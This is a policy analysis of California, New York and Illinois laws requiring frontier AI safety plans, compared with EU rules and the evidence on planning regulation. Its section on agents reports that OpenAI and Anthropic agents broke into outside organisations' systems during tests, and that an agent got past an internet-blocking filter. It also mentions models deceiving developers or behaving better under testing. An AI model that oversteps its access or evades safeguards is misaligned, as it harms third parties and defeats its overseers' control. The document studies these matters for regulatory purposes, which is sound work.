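California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), dates from September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with the wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, most of which matches SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

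The European column of the table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares frontier AI rules. The European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan required from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, for companies that signed the code |
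| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the European AI Office designates |
| **What the plan covers** | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten | Similar topics, but more kinds of risk |
| **Must it be followed?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it |
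| **Who checks** | No routine check | A new state office, with no duty to audit | An independent auditor, every year | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators with exceptions |
| **Changing the plan** | Publish the change and the reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Regular review |
| **Reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
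| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The European code is a detailed, voluntary way to meet these duties. When it came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

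### Who has to write a plan

The state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All of these developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must write a plan. A small company with a very dangerous model could therefore be exempt from writing one.

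CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The European rules would cover all of them. CSIS infers that the state laws cover only xAI and OpenAI in practice, but they probably cover more developers, because Epoch has to estimate training runs that companies rarely describe, and the laws apply once a developer starts training a large enough model, whether or not it is released.

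The laws also cover a narrow set of harms. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

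### Ten topics and no standard

A plan under any of the state laws must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- following national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing those results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
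- using outside assessors
- updating the plan
- protecting unreleased models from theft
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure staff carry the plan out
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that evade oversight

The list sets the topics a developer must write about but leaves the conclusions to the developer. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For example, one developer could write that it stops a release if a model can help a biology student make a pathogen, and another that it stops a release only if the model can do all the work unaided. Both would have set a threshold and complied with the law.

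An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final text requires them only to describe how they approach each topic. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which is somewhat stricter and may matter if the attorney general ever has to argue that a plan is too vague.

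In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls these laws necessary steps but says they do not guarantee adequate plans. It wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards and examiners to check that a developer follows its plan and that the plan is good enough. Developers know the technology best, so ARI would let them contribute to the standards but not write them.

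### The duty to follow the plan

All three state laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan. This makes them stricter than the Massachusetts toxics law, which lets a plant ignore its own plan. The laws also prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

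The duty to follow a safety plan requires only what the plan promises. A developer that promises "two weeks of testing by an outside laboratory before every release" breaks the law if it stops after one week, while one that promises "outside testing where appropriate" probably does not. The laws therefore give developers a reason to promise less.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion could gain $40 million by skipping its promised testing and releasing a model two weeks early. If California, New York and Illinois all caught it and each imposed the maximum fine for a first violation, it would pay $3 million. The European maximum would be $600 million, so even a 10 per cent chance of that fine would outweigh the gain, provided the European Commission treated skipping the testing as a breach of the Act.

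This comparison understates the pressure on developers. Being caught in a violation would also damage a company's reputation with customers and governments, and the state laws set penalties per violation without saying how to count violations. If each release or each day counted separately, the total penalty could grow quickly.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois state explicitly that their laws create no right for private parties to sue over violations.

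### Who checks

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. It also receives a summary of the risks from each large developer's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law does not require the office to approve plans or inspect developers. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay its costs. Every two years, they must file a statement with the office listing their owners and contacts, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without one.

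Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, says Illinois's law is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. Developers must hire an auditor each year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

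The auditor checks compliance but does not judge the quality of the plan, so it will find nothing wrong if a developer sets its danger threshold too high and follows the plan exactly. Despite the rule on fees, the auditor has a reason to please the developer, which chooses and pays it. The public receives a redacted version of the report, and ordinarily so does the state.

Compulsory outside checks have been hard to pass elsewhere. A draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement, according to the CalMatters history. New York also dropped a third-party requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Under both laws, developers must now describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors were involved in judging each new model. The European code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already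 considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on risk mitigation, said companies should not "grade their own homework", but industry said that even this qualified requirement went beyond the Act.

California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Legislators removed similar protections from New York's law before it was final, which weakens the law because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a promised test never took place.

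### Plans rewritten by their authors

A developer must review its plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's permission to make the change, and the justification does not have to show that the new plan is at least as safe as the old one.

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for severe risks, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety work.

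If the policy counts as Anthropic's plan under SB 53, the change was lawful as long as the company published and explained it on time. An auditor under the Illinois law would then judge the company by the new text. The old pledge may have had little value if Anthropic was never going to keep it while its competitors carried on, but the case shows that a developer with a legal duty to follow its plan can still revise the plan to drop its most demanding promise.

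ARI says that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will", and proposes minimum standards that never fall below the level already set. Regulators could relax a technical requirement if safety science advanced, but could not accept a lower margin of safety. This could make developers more cautious about what they promise, because they could not withdraw a pledge once the regulator had adopted it as a minimum. It would also stop developers from weakening their commitments because a competitor had done so.

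### Grades from outside

In 2024, companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that included publishing a safety plan. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades companies on whether they have kept these promises. According to CSIS, Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers received a C or worse.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers in its AI Safety Index, using 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety plans and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute called the industry "fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals" and found that only three of the seven developers reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

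These grades partly measure disclosure. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing will look the same as one that does not test at all. State law should make the two easier to tell apart, because large developers must now summarise their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. The 2025 index came out before SB 53 took effect, so it is better used as a baseline than as evidence of how developers responded to the law. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, which may affect how it weighs the indicators.

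The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reached a more favourable result in a 2025 study, cited by CSIS, which found a great deal of agreement between several developers' published plans and the European code. This is weak evidence that the plans are good, because the same few companies advised the people who wrote the code and the state laws, so the rules and the plans could be expected to resemble each other. The agreement does suggest that most large developers could comply on paper without changing much.

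### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. California's law requires a developer's plan to cover internal uses of its models, such as these tests, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice what their models had done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in wrongly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Monitoring and containment therefore failed at both companies.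 That does not prove that either company broke its plan, since a developer can follow a plan that overlooks a danger.

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to revise its safety rules. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Despite OpenAI's first changes, an agent in one of its training runs got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, and the company announced a wider pause.

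It is doubtful whether the state laws would require a developer to report a break-in like these. They define a critical safety incident in four ways:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

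An attack that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can qualify only under the last of these, and lawyers could dispute what counts as deception and what "materially" means. The European code would be more likely to cover such an attack, because it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

The public cannot find out from California whether the companies reported anything, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. California's first annual summary, which will combine and anonymise the details, is due in January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Because only a handful of developers are covered, officials may have to leave out most of the details a reader would need to judge a particular plan.

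In September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission does not enforce the state planning laws, so its findings may not settle whether the companies followed their plans.

### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can override SB 53. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed limiting federal funds to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state AI laws. In August ARI reported that Congress was still weighing a range of measures, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a proposal for a federal law.

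Federal officials have intervened in particular model releases even without a new law. An order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. According to CSIS, the government also used export controls that month to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. ARI says the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. These interventions do not depend on what a developer's plan says, so a company that has followed its plan could still have its model blocked.

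The state laws already let some federal rules substitute for their own. A developer in California or New York can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. ARI would let compliance with federal rules satisfy equivalent or weaker state requirements, while leaving states free to set stricter ones. The White House proposal would override existing and future state AI laws, so if Congress adopted it, the audits Illinois requires might never begin.

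## Which findings carry over to AI safety plans?

Laws on frontier AI safety plans are too new to have produced results, so the case for them depends on evidence from other industries. Research on how planning laws fail applies well to AI: firms write the document, inspectors check that it exists, and little changes unless somebody checks more than that. The evidence that planning laws work applies less well, because it comes mostly from common harms at large numbers of sites, and some of it from firms that saved money by reducing the harm.

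### The case for a leash

Coglianese, who with Lazer named management-based regulation, now recommends it for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that politicians who call for AI "guardrails" are using the wrong model. A guardrail keeps cars on a road that already exists. A fixed standard similarly requires regulators to know in advance which methods or results are safe, but they know less about AI than its developers do. AI systems also differ in their uses, internal design and training data, all of which keep changing.

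Suppose a regulator bans developers from using race as an input. A model could still discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from checking for this.

Coglianese and Crum would instead put AI on a "leash", which lets it explore under human oversight. Firms would have to document what each system is for, list the ways it could fail, test it for weaknesses by attacking it themselves, watch for harm after release, and let regulators or outside auditors see the records. The duties would be stricter for more dangerous systems and for firms with worse records, and a regulator might have to approve the plan. Fixed rules could still cover well-understood dangers. For example, a regulator might require chatbots to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

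Coglianese and Crum apply the idea to a self-driving test car that hit and killed a woman in Arizona one night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognize her as a pedestrian, and the backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, but the missing test is easier to identify after the crash than before it.

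They support the claim that planning laws reduce harm with one sentence citing two studies, and they add that good results are "never guaranteed". The studies are Bennear's, on toxic releases, and Minor and Parrett's *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (2017). American meat and poultry plants must also do HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control point) planning. Minor and Parrett applied a difference-in-differences comparison to federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They estimate that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compare well with its costs.

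The planning duty may not account for all of the estimated fall in illnesses. The FDA's juice rule also required processors to cut the number of germs by a factor of 100,000, a "5-log" standard described in Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the planning duty and this fixed standard. Illnesses also come in outbreaks, and one large outbreak before the rule could account for much of the fall.

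The same kind of planning may have done little for seafood. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, reports that illnesses from oysters in the United States nearly doubled by 2011 despite the rule. People eat oysters raw, so there is no step at which the processor can remove the contamination. There was no comparison group, so the rule may still have prevented some illnesses. But the explanation matters for AI because a plan can reduce only the hazards that a firm knows how to control.

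Coglianese and Crum's main examples of AI harm are car crashes, social media posts that encourage suicide, and biased classification. Like juice poisoning, these harms happen often enough to be counted, but the state laws on frontier AI plans cover only catastrophes. The two studies therefore support a general planning law for AI more strongly than they support the laws that states have passed.

### Objections

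Critics doubt that anyone can plan for harms nobody has foreseen. Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes "that cannot be known ex ante", and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology. Howell prefers rules for particular uses of AI. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS 2024) similarly finds that risk regulation works better for predictable, easily quantified harms than for "unknown unknowns".

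Coglianese and Crum reply, in effect, that a planning duty makes a firm look for harms and define them more clearly. That would help with dangers that a careful search can find, but it does not answer Howell's objection about those it would miss. Still, learning from harm is a poor alternative when the first event could kill thousands.

Coglianese was more guarded in *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, an essay in The Regulatory Review on the Paris climate agreement, under which each country writes its own plan. He and Nash had interviewed managers subject to the Massachusetts toxics law, and for quite a few of them planning had become largely a paperwork exercise once they had made the easiest and cheapest changes. He added that the conditions that lead regulators to choose planning laws also make it hard to ensure that firms plan sincerely. He also defended laws that let firms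 ignore their plans, because enforcing the plans punishes firms for setting ambitious goals. That criticism of enforcement applies to the state AI laws.

These objections would be more damaging if regulators had a better alternative. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to new medicines, where a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may sell the product. This works for drugs partly because regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and trials are often large enough to measure how often it does. Nobody has a comparable list of what can go wrong with AI. A regulator would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and might never learn of some models.

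Carpenter and Ezell think these obstacles may shrink as testing improves. For now, the obstacles support Coglianese and Crum's view that a planning law may often be the only practical option. But the lack of a list of dangers weakens planning too, since the developer has to find the dangers before it can plan against them.

### Seven points of comparison

| | Earlier industries | Frontier developers | Like or unlike |
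|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitability for planning** | Firms vary and harm is hard to measure | Methods keep changing and harm is hard to measure | Like |
| **Reward for planning** | Often lower costs | Often delay | Mostly unlike |
| **Hazard analysis** | Established methods | Methods still in development | Unlike |
| **Number of firms** | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | A handful | Unlike |
| **Skilled inspectors** | Often lacking | Mostly lacking so far | Like |
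| **Harm** | Common, or rare but familiar | Possibly without precedent | Unlike |
| **Pace of change** | Slower than the planning cycle | Faster than the planning cycle | Unlike |

Frontier AI meets Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for a planning law, though not quite for the reason Coglianese and Crum give. They describe the variety among all uses of AI, from cancer screening to film recommendations. The few companies that train the largest models are much more alike, so a regulator might find one good practice and require it of them all. That is difficult because the best practice may soon be out of date. Harm is also hard to measure, because no test shows how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon.

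### Rewards and methods

A factory that plans to use less solvent may save money, but an AI developer that plans more safety testing usually delays its product while competitors release theirs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists competitive pressure and judgment-proofness among the distortions that leave room for insurers to make firms safer. A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

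Suppose extra testing costs a developer $20 million and lowers the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The testing is worth $50 million to society. If the developer's owners can lose at most $50 billion, the testing is worth only $5 million to them, so they will skip it.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm in this position has to face penalties both for failing to plan and for failing to act. The Massachusetts approach, in which a plant plans and then does whatever is profitable, would achieve little. It might still work for precautions that protect the developer, such as guarding unreleased models against theft or keeping its agents from attacking other companies. If planning laws change AI developers' behaviour, they will probably change security first and decisions to delay a release last. Trout thinks insurers could play a large role in frontier AI, but only if governments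 intervene to make this happen.

Hazard analysis is also less mature for AI. Engineers know the strengths and limits of the inspection methods that pipeline operators can choose from. Under regulations from 1992, offshore operators in Britain have had to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough. Carmakers have an international safety standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that AI developers lack comparable standards.

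*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, says that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers' plans typically do not set explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike plans in aviation or nuclear power. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison that found developers' plans generally do not refer to the wider risk management literature.

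Existing tests have known blind spots. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, tends to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also say that advanced models may behave better in tests than in use, a problem that does not arise when testing steel pipes.

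PG&E could have found the bad weld at San Bruno with a different inspection method, but an AI developer might use the best method available, follow its plan exactly and still miss the danger. Ramirez Harrington found that mandatory planning had more effect on plants that already had some knowledge of pollution prevention, so a planning duty may achieve less in a field where everyone is still learning. But frontier developers employ many of the people best placed to invent the missing methods, and a duty to test could give them a reason to do so.

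### A few developers and the people who check them

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, whereas Bennear's study covered more than 31,000 plants. Having so few companies to regulate makes a law harder to evaluate but much easier to enforce. Cal-OSHA could inspect about one workplace in 80 each year, while a small team could read every frontier developer's plan, interview its staff and watch its tests.

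Governments can supervise firms closely, as they do in banking. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of May 2022, and regulators track hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that having few firms in an industry may help make strict regulation feasible.

An average improvement also matters less when one careless firm could cause most of the harm. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and a fifth has a 2 per cent chance. If a law halves the risk at the first four and changes nothing at the fifth, the total risk falls only from about 2.4 per cent to 2.2 per cent. Short and Toffel found that firms with poor records were the least likely to keep their commitments, which suggests the worry is realistic.

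Earlier planning laws often relied on inspectors who could see that a plan existed but could not judge its quality. The AI laws may have the same weakness, since California's has no routine checks. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms will "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and say that lawmakers must decide who audits developers and what information the auditors get. Carpenter and Ezell observe that many developers hesitate to share details of their models and may have no records of some internal tests.

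Even a strong regulator can lose track of what companies promise to do later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another eight for review. An AI developer's promise to monitor a model after release is similar, because the company already has what it wanted by the time it has to keep the promise. In California's workplaces, citing a firm only for a missing document did not reduce injuries, and that finding probably transfers to AI better than any estimate of benefits.

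### Unfamiliar harms and fast change

The evidence for planning laws is strongest for toxic releases, juice safety and workplace injuries. It is weakest for explosions and blowouts, which are closer to what the AI laws aim to prevent. Developers planning for a model that escapes control also have no past catastrophe to study, unlike engineers planning for explosions at chemical plants.

Good precedents are hard to find. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched all US federal agencies for models that AI regulators might learn from. They tried to measure how much each agency dealt with rare, severe risks by counting relevant terms in its regulations, but dropped the measure because they could not get valid results. On their other measures, which included expertise and enforcement against large companies, the Environmental Protection Agency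 ranked far ahead of the other agencies. Most of the evidence on planning laws and pollution also concerns releases that plants report to that agency, but this does not show that toxic releases resemble rare catastrophes.

Safety plans may go out of date faster at AI developers than at factories. A Massachusetts plant updates its plan every two years, and its processes may change little in between. Bommasani and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the notable frontier models of March 2025, and both companies have since replaced their leading models several times. The state laws require a developer to review its plan only once a year, but it must also summarise its risk assessment for each new model, so the summaries keep pace with releases.

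Fast change in AI might also keep planning useful for longer. In Massachusetts, plants found fewer improvements through repeated planning once they had made the easy ones, except where the technology changed. Frontier developers will have new dangers and safeguards to consider every year, so the decline that Bennear saw after about six years may not apply to them. This is only a hypothesis, and developers could equally well respond to constant change by keeping their plans vague.

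### What a study of the AI laws could measure

No good comparison group exists. Developers not covered by the laws are smaller or train less powerful models. The staggered start dates in California, New York and Illinois will not help much, because the same companies fall under all three laws and probably use the same safety practices everywhere.

There are too few developers for ordinary statistics. Suppose a study scores six developers before and after a law. If the law did nothing and each developer were equally likely to get better or worse, all six would improve 1 time in 64, but five or more would improve about 1 time in 9. Only improvement at all six would meet the usual 5 per cent standard, and even that could reflect a trend across the industry rather than the law.

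Counting catastrophes is hopeless at this scale, so a study would have to use measures of safety practice.

| Measure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of incidents** | Developers' reports to the states | Better monitoring raises the count |
| **Time taken to notice and fix a fault** | The same reports, if they include dates | Few cases, some of them old faults that only better monitoring reveals |
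| **Share of promises kept** | Published plans and Illinois audits | Vague promises are easy to keep |
| **Outside tests of safeguards** | Evaluators with access to the models | Passing a test does not rule out disaster |

Researchers can use the plans that companies published before California's law took effect as a baseline for promises. They could list the promises in each version that an outsider can check, and record which ones the developer kept, loosened or dropped. They would also need to score every developer against the same list of practices, so that a developer that promised less did not appear to have improved.

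The time a firm takes to identify an incident is a useful measure because it can be tracked without a catastrophe. OpenAI took a week to establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If such delays shrank to hours over several years, monitoring would have improved. But the states define incidents narrowly, so legislators would have to extend the definitions to near misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

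Outside tests can provide larger samples. Suppose evaluators get dangerous help from a model in 80 of 400 attempts, and from the developer's next model in 48 of 400. The fall from 20 to 12 per cent is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance if the attempts are independent. Evaluators would have to keep the attempts secret and add new ones, since a developer could train its model to refuse the old ones. Testing several models this way would show whether safeguards were improving, but not whether the law was the reason.

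Random audits would come closer to showing cause. The state laws list ten topics that every plan must cover, so six developers provide 60 developer-topic pairs. Each year a regulator could choose five topics at random for each developer and audit them in depth. Reviewers who did not know which topics the regulator had chosen would then score all ten. Comparing audited and unaudited topics within the same developer would remove the effects of differences between developers and of any trend that affects all topics equally.

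Suppose each of the 60 combinations starts with one weakness, and developers fix 60 per cent of them where the regulator audits and 30 per cent elsewhere. A study with one year of data would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. If audits raised the share only to 45 per cent, the chance would be less than one in four, and the study would need several years of data.

This design could understate the effect of audits, because a developer that expects one may improve every topic. Reviewers who find an urgent danger in an unaudited topic must report it at once, which would spoil the comparison for that topic. The design would also measure the effect of auditing a plan, not of requiring one. Most large developers wrote plans before any law required them, so a law mainly adds pressure to keep them.

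Illinois is already set to require yearly audits, and New York's new office could run the random selection if legislators gave it the power to audit. States would also have to let researchers see confidential reports under strict conditions. Ideally, before seeing any data, the researchers would publish how large an improvement would count as success.

### Adopt the laws, or treat them as unproven?

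Supporters can argue that a planning law is the best tool available. Regulators cannot yet write good fixed standards for most severe AI risks or run a drug-style approval system. A planning law makes developers produce some of the knowledge needed for both. Bommasani and colleagues call for policies that generate evidence for later decisions. On this view, a planning law could be worth having even if its first plans are poor.

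Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest ways to assess AI regulation when nobody can estimate its benefits. One is break-even analysis, which calculates how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost. Suppose the laws cost developers a total of $100 million a year. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the laws are worth having if they lower its yearly chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, they would have to lower it by 10 points. A cheap law against an enormous harm therefore needs only a small effect to break even, but the calculation cannot show that the law achieves even the 0.1 points, and accident records could not confirm so small a change.

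Sceptics would treat planning laws as unproven for catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of developers' safety plans uncertain, noting few outside assessments and no standardised external audits. Neither of the studies that Coglianese and Crum cite is about disasters. A plan may also reassure the public and legislators without making anyone safer, as the rules for offshore drilling did before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

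The disagreement is partly about the alternative to a planning law. If the alternative is no rule, the weak evidence is enough to justify a low-cost law, because the harm could be enormous and Coglianese and Crum's argument about regulators' limited knowledge is sound. If the alternative is minimum standards with regular inspection, the evidence gives no reason to prefer plans alone, and Coglianese and Crum allow for using both. Gibson and Tang would treat regulation as an option that a government can expand, revise or abandon as it learns more. That option is worth little unless the states collect and share the data they need to decide when to use it.
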